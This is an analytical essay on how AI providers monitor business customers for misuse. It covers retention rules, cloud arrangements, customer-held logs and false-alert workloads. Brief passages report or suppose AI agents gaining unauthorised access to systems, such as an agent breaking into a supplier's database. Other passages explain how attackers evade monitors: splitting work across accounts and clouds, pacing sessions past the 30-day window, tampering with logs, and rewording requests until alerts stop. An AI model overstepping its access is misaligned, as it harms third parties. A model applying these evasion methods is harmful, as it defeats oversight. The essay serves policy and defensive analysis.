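The cryptographer Benny Pinkas reviewed the system's mathematical proofs for Apple and found them sound. *A Review of the Cryptography Behind the Apple PSI System* (Pinkas, 2021) compares the plan with ordinary cloud scanning, in which a company processes every photo in readable form. Apple's system would have revealed only matching photos, and only after many had accumulated. Pinkas also calls the chance of a wrong match negligible, but this refers to errors in comparing hashes. The proofs do not cover different images that happen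 to have the same hash.

Pinkas reaches the opposite conclusion from Abelson and colleagues partly because they start from different baselines. Apple's system is more private than a service that reads every photo, but less private than a phone that checks none. The plan would have increased privacy if it replaced scanning in the cloud, but reduced it if it led to the scanning of photos that nobody would otherwise have checked.

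### The law in Europe and Britain

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse, often called Chat Control, that included scanning encrypted content. In November 2025 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, approved a weaker negotiating position with no explicit duty to scan all private messages. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes critics who expected the new text to indirectly pressure companies to scan anyway.

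Interim rules let companies scan readable messages voluntarily while the EU negotiates a permanent law. Telecompaper's *EU council seeks to reinstate interim measures against online child sexual abuse* reports that the Council wanted to let companies "resume" voluntary detection, which implies that the previous rules had lapsed. In July 2026 the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, which allows this scanning until 3 April 2028. The regulation expressly excludes end-to-end encrypted communications, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

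Negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law too, and the German news site netzpolitik concludes that this should also exclude client-side scanning. They still disagree about readable messages. In *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, Meister (2026) describes the choice as between letting services scan all users voluntarily and requiring them to scan suspects. Anoni.net summarises a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that records the positions.

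| Who | What services could look for | Whose messages |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine governments | Known images, new images and grooming | All users |
| Several other governments | Known and new images | All users |
| Some governments | Known images | All users |
| European Parliament | Known images | Specific users, with advance approval |

Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* that the sixth round of political talks ended in late September without a deal on private chats. The next round is due on 8 December. If it fails, the interim rules remain in force.

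In Britain, the regulator Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023. *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) introduces the stricter requirements that Ofcom published on 16 November 2026. Martin reports that large platforms would have to look for abuse images that no one has catalogued, but only in content that users share publicly. In encrypted chats, a platform may judge a whole group by its profile picture, description or coded terms. Ofcom acknowledges that this could interfere significantly with privacy. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

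Campaigners had asked for client-side scanning, but Ofcom replied that the Act gives it no power to regulate devices. It left open the use of section 121, which lets it issue a technology notice ordering a company to use accredited software to find abuse images, including in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for such software came into force only in September, and Ofcom has not announced that any tool meets them.

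### Which objections apply to agents

The operator of an encrypted messenger never needs to read a message, but an AI provider's servers must usually process prompts in readable form. The provider can therefore check requests on its own machines, without putting a scanner on customers' devices. This does not break end-to-end encryption, since the requests never had it, and it does not add vulnerable software to a billion phones. By Pinkas's baseline, an automated check that reveals only serious findings improves privacy if the provider's staff could otherwise read everything. Trusted execution environments, which hide data even from the operator of the machine, would make AI services more like encrypted messengers.

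The objection about private space is stronger for stored history. Abelson and colleagues count any system meant to be a private space as a client, whatever technology it uses. By that definition, automated review of logs that a customer encrypts with its own keys is client-side scanning, even if the review runs in a cloud data centre.

Many of the people affected by Apple's plan could only accept the scanning or give up iCloud Photos. By contrast, a bank that buys agents can negotiate over what the provider looks for, who reviews the findings and when the provider must announce a change, and it can buy from a competitor if it dislikes the terms. This weakens the objection that scanning is imposed on people, but only for customers with bargaining power. A two-person company usually has to accept the standard terms, and people whose emails a bank's agent reads take no part in the negotiations.

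The risk that monitoring will be extended to new purposes is at least as great with agents. Apple's list could find only copies of particular images, so a new target would have required new hashes. A monitor built on a language model follows written instructions, and one added sentence could make it search for customers developing a rival product or employees organising a union. Governments could demand such changes, and a provider could also have its own commercial reasons to make them. A contract can limit what the monitor searches for, but the customer needs some way to check that the provider complies. A checksum like the one Apple published could prove that the same instructions apply to every customer, but the provider would still have to show someone what those instructions contain.

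Secret criteria are also a problem in detecting AI misuse, but the reason for the secrecy is different. The law prevents Apple from showing its users abuse images, whereas an AI provider keeps its criteria secret mainly because attackers could use them to avoid detection. The provider could legally show them to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, but it has good reason not to show them to every customer, since a customer may be the attacker.

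False matches are a much bigger problem for agents, because Apple was looking for copies of known images, while an AI provider is trying to recognise an intention that can appear in almost any wording. Apple measured three false matches in 100 million photos. Anthropic's weapons safeguard flagged about one exchange in 2,000. If it flagged harmless exchanges at that rate, an honest company with 100,000 exchanges a day would collect about 50 flags daily and pass a threshold of 30 on the first day. A provider would have to scale the threshold to each customer's usage, and even then an honest security company would exceed it.

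Scanning text was already a difficulty in the dispute over encrypted messages. Abelson and colleagues describe a list of about 5,000 words for drugs and guns that Europol, the EU's police agency, uses to search messages. They warn that if the list were used on everyone's phone, it would flag hunters, gun collectors and writers. Today's language models judge context far better than a word list does, but Ofcom, the British regulator, remains cautious. Martin reports that it dropped a proposal to make platforms detect fraud automatically because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for detecting images of child sexual abuse. The misuse that AI providers look for is much more like fraud than like known abuse images.

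Private set intersection, like the hash lists that platforms share, would catch only what attackers reuse exactly, such as a stolen password or the address of a server. It would miss most of the three-firm attack, because the requests share only the manufacturer's name, which no list of known threats would include. Apple's threshold would not help either, since it combines evidence only within one account.

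Abelson and colleagues note that a central server can compare content across large numbers of accounts, as spam filters do, but a scanner on one device cannot. Scanning each customer separately has the same limitation. The European Parliament's approach protects innocent users by requiring grounds for suspicion before a search, but when an attack is divided well across accounts, no account provides those grounds until someone compares it with the others.

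A hostile customer could also tamper with the scanner. Bhowmick and colleagues state that Apple's protocol does not guarantee a correct result if the device is malicious, because a device can always hide data and cause an undercount. Decentralized Thoughts adds that a device could send random values, or so many dummy vouchers that Apple could no longer pick out the real shares. Apple could tolerate this risk because most people cannot modify the software on an iPhone. A company that runs agents on its own servers controls all the software there. It could give the scanner a sanitized copy of its logs, delete the sessions that show misuse, or test different wordings until one passed. Unlike Apple, the provider has already handled the original requests on its own servers. It could keep a count or a hash of each request, much like the counters in message franking, to expose gaps in the customer's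 log, but even that small record would break a strict promise to keep nothing.

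## Provider-held logs with restricted access

The simplest remedy for missing evidence is for the provider to keep every prompt and response for a fixed time, where the customer cannot edit them. Software compares these records, and staff may read them only in limited circumstances. In June 2026 Anthropic extended this arrangement to customers who had zero data retention (ZDR), and many of them objected.

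### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Mythos 5 went only to approved partners. Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, went on general sale. Anthropic added the 5.1 versions of both in August and the 5.2 versions in November, so its *Covered Models* now lists six models. The rule applies to these models wherever a customer buys them, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Weaker models and consumer plans keep their earlier terms.

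A company with ZDR can switch on retention in one workspace, use Fable there and keep ZDR in the others. On Microsoft's cloud, it needs a separate subscription to do this. This arrangement limits how much sensitive material Anthropic stores, but it also helps a careful attacker, who can run the revealing steps on an older model under ZDR and only the innocuous ones on Fable.

Anthropic named Best-of-N jailbreaking, state espionage and data extortion as misuse that is visible only across many requests. In September it argued that a provider must store data long enough to correlate it "across time and accounts". Those accounts could all belong to one customer, and Anthropic does not say whether its software also compares data from different business customers.

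Reviewers at Anthropic cannot suppress or alter the log that records each time they open a conversation. Engineers often build such logs by storing a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks every later link. The log deters snooping only if someone independent reads it. Eligible customers can get their own record of staff access, and Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) lets any business customer pay for an audit, normally no more than once a year. In July Anthropic also referred customers to a white paper on the threats to the stored data and the controls against them, titled *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review* according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*.

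Software deletes the data after 30 days unless a classifier has flagged it, it is needed for a safety investigation, or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The amount of flagged material could become large. If a company collected 50 flags a day, as in the earlier example, and Anthropic kept each flagged exchange for the full two years it allows itself, Anthropic would be storing about 36,500 of that company's exchanges.

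### One model, several clouds

When Fable was released, customers of Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models, had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary. By July, Anthropic's instructions stated that the retained data stayed in AWS. AWS's *Data retention* describes the June data-sharing setting as obsolete and its replacement, aws_review, as a review that AWS carries out itself. AWS stores all Fable traffic for up to 30 days and checks it with classifiers, and AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. Anthropic receives no content. If a customer's account is set to zero retention, Bedrock refuses its requests to Fable.

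AWS keeps much less from most of the OpenAI models it sells. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. These logs would probably contain nothing from the three-firm attack.

Google Cloud has three sets of terms. For its ordinary models, Google may log prompts for up to 90 days after a classifier flags something suspicious. For what it calls Google Frontier Models, currently a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity limits, it may log prompts and responses inside the customer's own environment for up to 30 days. Software turns them into anonymised "shingles", overlapping fragments of text used to recognise similar prompts. Large customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from human review under these two sets of terms.

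Google's strictest terms cover other companies' most capable models, including Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT Astra. Google keeps logs of everything for up to 30 days, and its employees may read flagged prompts. A customer's encryption keys do not protect these logs, so the customer cannot cut off access by withdrawing a key. Google also requires Fable customers to let it share the data with Anthropic, although Anthropic states in its instructions that retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's software inspects the logs there.

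Microsoft's terms depend on who operates the model. For models it hosts itself, including OpenAI's, Microsoft looks for signs of repeated abuse and then selects a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. Software examines the sample first, without storing it, and people review it if necessary. Microsoft stores each customer's data for human review separately, and employees retrieve entries one request at a time with a manager's approval. OpenAI does not see any of this data. Approved customers can turn off storage and human review, though Microsoft warns that detection may then be less accurate.

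Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models. Customers can have their prompts processed on Microsoft's machines or Anthropic's, but Anthropic is the data processor in both cases (Tech Wire Asia, 2026). Content flagged by automated safeguards can go to Anthropic's safety staff even if the customer chose Microsoft's machines, according to InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

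| Model and seller | Content in storage | Who may read flagged content | Does the developer receive content? | Who can opt out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, from Anthropic | All, for 30 days | Anthropic reviewers | Yes | Eligible customers, temporarily |
| Fable, on Amazon Bedrock | All, for up to 30 days | AWS staff | No | Customers Anthropic approves |
| Fable, on Google Cloud | All, for up to 30 days | Google staff | Customers must allow it | Projects Anthropic approves |
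| Fable, on Microsoft Foundry | All, for 30 days | Anthropic reviewers | Yes | Eligible customers, temporarily |
| Most OpenAI models, on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic, for up to 30 days | Terms mention only automated checks | No | Eligible customers |
| OpenAI models, on Microsoft Foundry | A sample, after signs of abuse | Microsoft staff | No | Customers Microsoft approves |

Selling one model through several clouds divides the evidence further, and an attacker can open accounts with three sellers as easily as three accounts with one. Suppose the web-design studio buys Fable from Anthropic, the IT support firm uses it through Bedrock, and the backup company uses it through Google Cloud. All three requests are stored for 30 days, but AWS has only the password script and cannot know that anyone mapped the manufacturer's servers. Anthropic has the studio's request and perhaps the backup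 company's, but not the script.

The June arrangement on Bedrock would have brought these requests together at Anthropic. AWS and Anthropic gave up this combined view, which made the service more private. AWS promises only to withhold content, so the two companies could recover a little of that view by sharing conclusions, such as which customers AWS has suspended. Providers can also share account data. Microsoft gives model publishers the contact details and usage volumes of customers who buy through its marketplace, which could help Anthropic recognise a customer it has banned elsewhere.

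### What thirty days can catch

Keeping logs for 30 days works well against fast attacks. The espionage group that Anthropic stopped in 2025 worked at machine speed, as Best-of-N programs do. Thirty days of logs would also have covered the entire campaign of the thieves who ran break-ins through one stolen key for about three weeks.

A slow campaign may never have enough sessions in storage at once. Take the earlier example, in which the odds of a campaign start at one in a million and each mildly suspicious session multiplies them by four. If the provider keeps data for W days and the attacker runs one session every g days, the monitor can compare about W/g sessions at a time. The odds therefore cannot rise much above

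(1 / 1,000,000) × 4^(W/g).

| Time between sessions | Most sessions in a 30-day store | Highest odds of a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10 | About even |
| 5 days | 6 | About 1 in 240 |
| 1 week | 5 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 weeks | 3 | About 1 in 16,000 |

The odds for an attacker who works once a week stay at 1 in 1,000 throughout the campaign, because an old session leaves the store whenever a new one enters. With 90 days of data, the odds would become even in the tenth week. Anthropic publishes the length of its window, so attackers know how slowly they need to work. But waiting has a drawback for them, because stolen passwords expire and companies fix their software.

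Comparing accounts can partly make up for a short retention period. If ten accounts each run one session a month, a 30-day store holds no more than one or two sessions from any single account, but ten in total. Ten sessions are enough for an even chance of detecting the misuse if the provider can link the accounts.

The window also limits investigations that begin with a tip. If the manufacturer discovers the theft after six weeks and reports a suspicious address to Anthropic, the prompts that mentioned it will already have been deleted, unless a classifier flagged them at the time.

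Storage costs are too low to explain the choice of 30 days. A million tokens of English text take up about four megabytes. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing them for 30 days costs less than a hundredth of a cent. InfoQ gives the introductory price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5, a cheaper model than Fable, as $2 per million input tokens, about 25,000 times the storage cost. Searching the logs is more expensive, especially if a language model has to reread them all. But the main reasons to delete early are the risks to customers.

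### Objections to a stored copy

An intruder who copies a 30-day store of logs gets 720 times as much of a customer's data as one who reads live traffic for an hour. For a company whose agents write software, a month of prompts may contain most of its source code. Anthropic encrypts the store, separates customers within it and promises to report a breach within 48 hours of learning of it. But encryption does not help if the intruder controls the software that reads the logs, and that software needs access to all of them to compare them. Retaining logs therefore adds risk, although a fixed time limit keeps the loss far below what years of logs would expose.

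Some professional secrecy rules restrict which companies may hold the data at all. In the United States, a health-care company must sign a business associate agreement with any supplier that handles patient records for it. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) cites a customer who had such an agreement with AWS and did not know whether Anthropic would sign one for data sent through Bedrock. Restricting which Anthropic employees could read the records would not have replaced that agreement. Keeping the logs and the review inside AWS probably solves this customer's problem, which may help explain why the companies changed the arrangement.

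A court can also override a promise to delete. In May 2025, in the copyright case New York Times v. OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted, including ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted. A district judge upheld the order in June. The news publishers wanted evidence that the model reproduced their articles. The order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI had no stored output of theirs to preserve.

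In October 2025 the court ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations, effective 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside. The court later ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. A provider can therefore keep a promise to delete logs after 30 days only if no court orders it to preserve them first. Most of the affected users had no part in the dispute. Protective orders and the removal of names reduce the harm, but a project name or contract clause in a business prompt can still reveal its author.

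European customers also worry about the CLOUD Act, a US law that lets authorities demand data from American companies even if it is stored abroad. Moving the logs from Anthropic to AWS does not remove this risk, since both companies are American.

Customers also fear that logs kept for safety will be used for other purposes. Anthropic promises not to train models on business data without permission, but providers' monitoring terms cover more than the attacks they cite to justify them. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, Google may review data to detect violations of "any other contract terms such as use restrictions". AI companies often forbid customers to use a model's outputs to build a competing one, so they could use the same logs to protect their market as well as the public. Anthropic can also extend its rule without a new agreement by adding models to its list.

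Anthropic has already widened its access once. An earlier version of its *Service Specific Terms* stated that its technology on Bedrock and Google Cloud gave it no access to customers' content there. The current version makes an exception for the most capable models and overrides any ZDR promise for them. If a provider announces such a change, customers can leave, but leaving may be expensive for those who have built products on the model.

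### How customers reacted

Microsoft, which sells Claude to its own customers, began limiting its employees' use of Fable within a day of the launch. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft's lawyers were examining the retention terms. The company was worried about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* adds that investigating flagged material could have exposed it to a rival.

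Bedrock customers objected strongly because many had chosen the service to keep their data away from model developers. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in Securosis' *AWS Destroyed the Value Proposition for Bedrock* that sharing data with Anthropic removed the main reason to buy through AWS. InfoQ reports that companies had to update their supplier lists and re-examine the legal basis for each use, and that AWS gave their security teams no advance notice. One German user called the terms a deal breaker. Three days after the launch, Anthropic had AWS withdraw both models because of a US export control directive, which left very little time to see what the original arrangement could detect.

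Some reactions were mixed. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who stressed that Anthropic was keeping the data for safety review and not for training, but who saw a real problem for health care and finance. Anthropic says that the businesses it consulted over the summer generally understood the safety value of retention, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to accept. Anthropic chose which customers to consult, and InfoQ relied largely on comments from LinkedIn and Reddit, so neither source shows how many customers refused the model.

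Some complaints that summer were about where data was processed and would have arisen even if none had been retained. InfoQ quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, prohibits Anthropic's models on Foundry. Microsoft offered to keep processing within the EU for OpenAI's models but not for Claude.

In early September Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on Fable until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its system of customer-held logs, was ready. On Bedrock this exemption lasts until 31 December 2026. The 30-day retention rule still applies by default, and Anthropic extended it to two more models in November, so CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, overstates the change. Large regulated companies, which have their own security teams, are the most likely to qualify. A two-person firm still has to accept retention,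 and so would most attackers who pose as one. The exemption may therefore weaken detection less than the number of exempt requests suggests, except when thieves use an exempt company's credentials.

### The provider's role under data protection law

Anthropic adopted the rule voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. Neither law requires or forbids storing customers' prompts or comparing customers. The reporting duties may even discourage storage, since a provider that stores no prompts will discover fewer incidents it has to report.

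The main legal limits in Europe come from the GDPR, which applies whenever prompts contain personal data. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to process the data, from a processor, which acts on the controller's instructions. A bank that sends client records to a model is normally the controller, and the model's provider is its processor. But under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to process the data becomes a controller for that processing.

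The providers have written their contracts so that they remain data processors. Under Google's addendum, the customer instructs Google to store, review and aggregate the data. AWS tells customers that by choosing aws_review they are "explicitly instructing" it to retain their data. Under the terms for its most capable models, Anthropic may process data from cloud platforms on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's data processing addendum also bars the company from combining one customer's personal data with another's, except where data protection law allows.

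These clauses are fairly convincing when a provider checks a customer's logs for stolen credentials, because the customer benefits and could sensibly have asked for it. They are less convincing when a provider searches the bank's records for links to an attack by somebody else. The provider decides what to look for and whom to ban, while the bank did not choose the purpose, cannot change the search criteria and can refuse the instruction only by giving up the model. A regulator could well conclude that the provider is a controller for comparisons between customers, whatever the contract calls it.

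As a controller, the provider would need its own legal basis. The obvious one is legitimate interests, under Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, whose recitals include fraud prevention and network security among them. The provider would have to show that the processing is necessary and that the rights of the people whose data it processes do not outweigh its interest. Most of these people are the customer's employees and clients, who may not know that the provider exists. The provider would generally have to inform them or rely on an exemption. It would need a further justification for health records and other specially protected data.

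The GDPR protects personal data, not a manufacturer's name or a trade secret as such, and it permits temporary storage that has a valid purpose and legal basis. CX Today's report that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR is therefore too broad. A provider could compare some of the evidence in the three-firm attack without processing personal data, if it could separate that evidence from the usernames and emails around it.

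The necessity test could become harder to pass as alternatives improve. A provider cannot easily justify a central store of everyone's prompts if a less intrusive design would detect the same attacks. Anthropic has conceded that some customers can use Fable without such a store. Its best defence of the store would be evidence that comparing activity across customers catches attacks that reviewing each customer separately would miss.

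## Customer-held logs with automated review

OpenAI and Anthropic have each announced a way to monitor a customer's history without storing prompts centrally. The customer can keep the log in its own storage, where the provider's software can read it but the provider's staff cannot. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September as an alternative to its 30-day rule, and opened a public beta in November.

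Both systems are for business customers. As The Next Web points out, OpenAI's does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention (ZDR).

### One attack through two systems

Suppose the IT support firm from the earlier example carries out the whole attack on the manufacturer by itself. On Monday, the firm uses one account to ask an agent which of the manufacturer's servers outsiders can reach. On Wednesday, it uses a second account to ask for the script that tests passwords. On Friday, it uses a third account to have the agent compress the folders and copy them to outside storage. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider has deleted Monday's request long before Friday's arrives.

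With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI still checks each request individually, but the prompts and responses remain available on infrastructure that the firm controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys that the firm controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. Because the earlier requests are still available on Friday, automated systems can examine all three together. If they recognise an attack, OpenAI receives a safety signal containing only a category and a severity, such as "network intrusion, high", and decides whether to act against the firm. The firm receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff see the requests only if the firm shares them.

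With EFS, the record of each request, which Anthropic calls Sealed Safety Data, goes to the firm's own cloud account. The firm can encrypt it with its own keys, decide who has access and log every access. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer. Monitoring software analyses a rolling window of recent sessions. If a new request completes a suspicious pattern, the software creates a Safety Case, which the firm's security team can collect from the firm's storage or through an API. The team can also feed these cases into the system that collects its other security alarms. A Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to look those up in the firm's own records.

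The biggest difference is that OpenAI gets a signal whether or not the customer cooperates. Anthropic says flags go directly to the customer, whose staff take over from there, and its announcement doesn't mention a parallel signal to Anthropic.

| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content lies | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses this |
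| Who controls the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this |
| What reads the content | OpenAI's automated systems | Software run by Anthropic or, on some clouds, by the cloud provider |
| Period covered | Not stated in the preview | A rolling window of unstated length |
| What the provider receives | Category and severity | No signal mentioned in the announcement |
| What the customer receives | The full alert | A Safety Case |
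| Who can act on the alert | OpenAI and the customer | The customer |

EFS has three options that a customer can choose separately: its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review. A company could therefore leave its logs with Anthropic and switch off only human review.

How long the logs are kept determines how slow an attack the software can catch. The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer deletes its records after three days, Monday's request will be gone by Friday. Anthropic justified its 30-day rule by arguing that effective detection requires storing data for "a meaningful period of time", but its announcement sets no minimum retention period for EFS.

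The software does not necessarily run where the log is stored. Anthropic warns that cloud companies will charge customers for reading the stored data and moving it out of storage, which suggests that the software copies the data elsewhere, at least briefly, to analyse it. An intruder who controlled the software could still read what passed through it, but would no longer find every customer's history in one place.

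### Whether either system compares customers

Neither company's announcement makes clear whether the software compares customers with one another. OpenAI lists coordination "across accounts" among the risks it wants to detect and promises to find patterns in "related interactions", but does not define "related". That wording, like Anthropic's about correlating data across time and accounts, could refer to accounts at one firm or at several. Pogorelec's report on the EFS beta mentions patterns across requests but not across customers. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned a technical white paper for September, so the preview was not meant to be a full specification.

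Software that reads every customer's store could still compare logs kept in separate places by carrying information from one store to the next, such as the cluster centres in the stateful monitor that Brown and colleagues built. But the provider would then hold material derived from a customer's prompts outside that customer's storage, and would have to explain how this fits its promise of zero retention. Neither announcement describes carrying information between stores.

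The cloud provider runs EFS on Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude, so Anthropic cannot compare the content of a Bedrock customer's requests with those of a customer who buys directly from Anthropic. Amazon could at most compare its own customers with each other.

OpenAI could compare the signals it receives, but a category and a severity are too little information to connect three separate firms. If 100 of its customers each produced one signal for suspected hacking in the same week, there would be 161,700 possible groups of three. The manufacturer's name would identify the right group, but it is part of the content OpenAI has promised not to see. The original three-firm attack might produce no signals at all, because each firm sends only one request, which looks like ordinary work.

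Some of Anthropic's customers have customers of their own. Cognition, which sells autonomous software engineers built on models such as Claude, says in its endorsement of EFS that customer data and identities "never leave our side". If Cognition kept all its clients' sessions in one store, a monitor that only compared accounts within Cognition would be comparing separate businesses. Anthropic says it is working to support such products, but does not say whether each client would get a separate store.

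Customer-held logs do allow one new comparison, across providers. A bank that uses models from both OpenAI and Anthropic could store both histories together and run its own monitor over them. The bank could then detect an employee or thief who splits the work between the two services, which neither provider can detect alone.

### When the customer is the victim

EFS looks specifically for signs of stolen or leaked credentials, and the owner of a stolen key is usually the best person to alert. A retailer knows that its chatbot has no reason to test the security of a political party's website, and it can cancel the key within minutes. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. If the owner had received and read a prompt alert, that could have prevented most of that use.

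Automated review of customer-held logs would have helped less against the French-speaking activist who switched between several keys. If those keys belonged to different customers, each customer would have seen only part of the campaign, and cancelling one key would have left the others working. Anthropic might not have learned that the thefts were connected unless the customers reported what they found.

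A thief who has broken into the customer's cloud account may be able to read the Safety Cases stored there, or delete them before anyone else reads them. The customer can reduce this risk by immediately sending every case to a separate alarm system that the cloud account's credentials can't access.

The employer can likewise identify a rogue employee more easily than the provider can. The provider may see only an API key that forty people share, while the employer's login records show who was using it. According to Anthropic, large companies already monitor their staff for this kind of risk and wanted similar monitoring for agents. The design works less well when the employee administers the logs or receives the alerts. A bank can give those jobs to different people, but a two-person company may have to send the alert to the person it is about.

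The third case is an agent that exceeds its instructions. Pogorelec gives the example of one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database or somebody else's system. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The customer knows what it asked the agent to do, while a monitor may have to infer this. The customer also normally wants the agent to stop.

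A customer may be reluctant to report misuse by its own agent. Suppose a haulage company's agent cannot find a delivery record and breaks into a supplier's database to get it. The haulage company receives the alert and fixes the agent's permissions, but keeps quiet because the supplier might sue. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's announcement requires it to do more, though its contracts may. OpenAI invites customers to share information voluntarily for an appeal, to clarify legitimate activity or to support an investigation. Anthropic's announcement leaves the response to the customer's own staff and does not mention reporting back.

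If customers do not report back, a flaw in the model could go unfixed. Customers share the same model, so an agent that breaks into a supplier's database at one company may do the same at another. OpenAI would at least notice an increase in signals of that type. Anthropic might have to rely on its real-time classifiers or on customers who choose to report the problem.

### When the customer is the attacker

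If criminals run the IT support firm, they will learn from a Safety Case that the monitor has flagged them. They will not investigate themselves, and they may start again under another name before anyone else finds out. Banks have a similar problem with money laundering, and many countries forbid them to tell a customer that they have reported a suspicious transaction.

Attackers could also use the alerts to practice, rewording an attack until it no longer produces a Safety Case. OpenAI's full alerts to customers carry the same risk, but OpenAI also receives its own signal and can suspend the customer during the practice. Private Safety Processing therefore looks better suited to handling a hostile customer than EFS does, at least as the two companies have described them.

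Hostile customers could also delete the stored sessions or withdraw the encryption key. The name Sealed Safety Data suggests some protection against tampering, but Anthropic's retention documentation does not explain what the seal does. A provider could refuse to serve a customer whose log it cannot read. Anthropic's API already rejects requests to Claude Fable 5 from organisations without the required retention setting, so a similar check for EFS seems technically simple.

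Real-time classifiers can still stop a request that is plainly harmful by itself. Anthropic offers a temporary ZDR arrangement to customers waiting for EFS. Its classifiers and enforcement systems cover all traffic under that arrangement, which it may withdraw in response to misuse. Pogorelec describes EFS as an additional layer, so the classifiers presumably keep running once a customer adopts it.

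The other defence is customer selection. EFS, like the temporary exemption, is available only to eligible organisations, so most attackers who pose as a small firm would probably still be subject to the 30-day rule. Selection may do more than the software to keep attackers from receiving their own alerts. If attackers instead steal an eligible company's credentials, the alert goes to that company, which has good reason to act.

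### A thousand false alerts a day

Suppose a provider's customers run a million harmless agent sessions a day, and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alerts a day.

Suppose there are also ten harmful sessions, and the monitor catches eight of them. Then only one alert in 126 is real. At ten minutes per alert, reviewing every alert takes 168 hours a day, which is full-time work for 21 people.

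Sending the alerts to customers divides this work among them, although very unevenly.

| Customer | Harmless sessions a day | False alerts | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-person company | 50 | One every 20 days | 10 minutes every 20 days |
| Medium-sized company | 1,000 | One a day | 10 minutes a day |
| Large bank | 100,000 | 100 a day | About 17 hours a day |

The bank needs two people to review alerts full-time. The small company has very little to review, but may have nobody who can tell a false alert from a real one.

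The workload depends heavily on the false positive rate, which neither announcement gives. At the 1.47 percent that Brown and colleagues measured in one test, the bank would get 1,470 false alerts a day and need about 31 reviewers. Both numbers could be much lower if one Safety Case covers many sessions, or if the software reports only the most serious patterns, though that higher threshold would also miss more attacks.

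Harmless sessions that look suspicious on Monday will still be in the rolling window on Tuesday, so the software may flag them again unless the customer sends back its reviewer's verdict and the software stores it. The provider also needs these verdicts to measure its false positive rate, because only the customer has seen the content. Neither announcement describes a way to return them.

OpenAI must decide whether to act on signals it cannot investigate. Most of them may be false, so it cannot reasonably suspend a customer after just one. It could wait for several. A customer with 1,000 harmless sessions a day averages one false alert, and if false alerts were independent, the chance of six or more in a day would be about 0.06 percent. With a threshold of six alerts a day, a provider with 1,000 such customers would still wrongly flag about four a week.

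Automated review would probably flag the same honest customers repeatedly, especially security companies. A reviewer who could see the content might recognise a legitimate job in a few minutes, whereas OpenAI would have to ask the customer.

### Appeals without the evidence

Suppose OpenAI suspends a law firm after several severe malware alerts. The firm's lawyers were analysing malware that someone had used against their client. They can check the sessions in their own logs and see that the alerts were wrong, but OpenAI's staff have only each alert's category and severity.

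OpenAI lets the firm share relevant information to support an appeal. The lawyers may be unable to, because the sessions contain the privileged documents they wanted ZDR to protect. They could remove the client's details or describe the work in general terms, but OpenAI would then have to decide how far to believe them. An independent reviewer bound by professional secrecy could read the sessions and report only a conclusion, but OpenAI did not offer this in its preview.

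A dishonest customer can submit harmless sessions and leave out the incriminating ones, or invent a conversation that explains the alert. Hashes or counts of the original requests could expose this, as they could when the customer runs a scanner, but OpenAI's preview doesn't mention hashes or counts.

Appeals are less of an issue with Safety Cases, because Anthropic's announcement does not link these cases to any penalty from Anthropic. If a customer wrongly suspects one of its employees, the employee would have to appeal to the customer. A customer blocked by a real-time classifier would still need to appeal to the provider.

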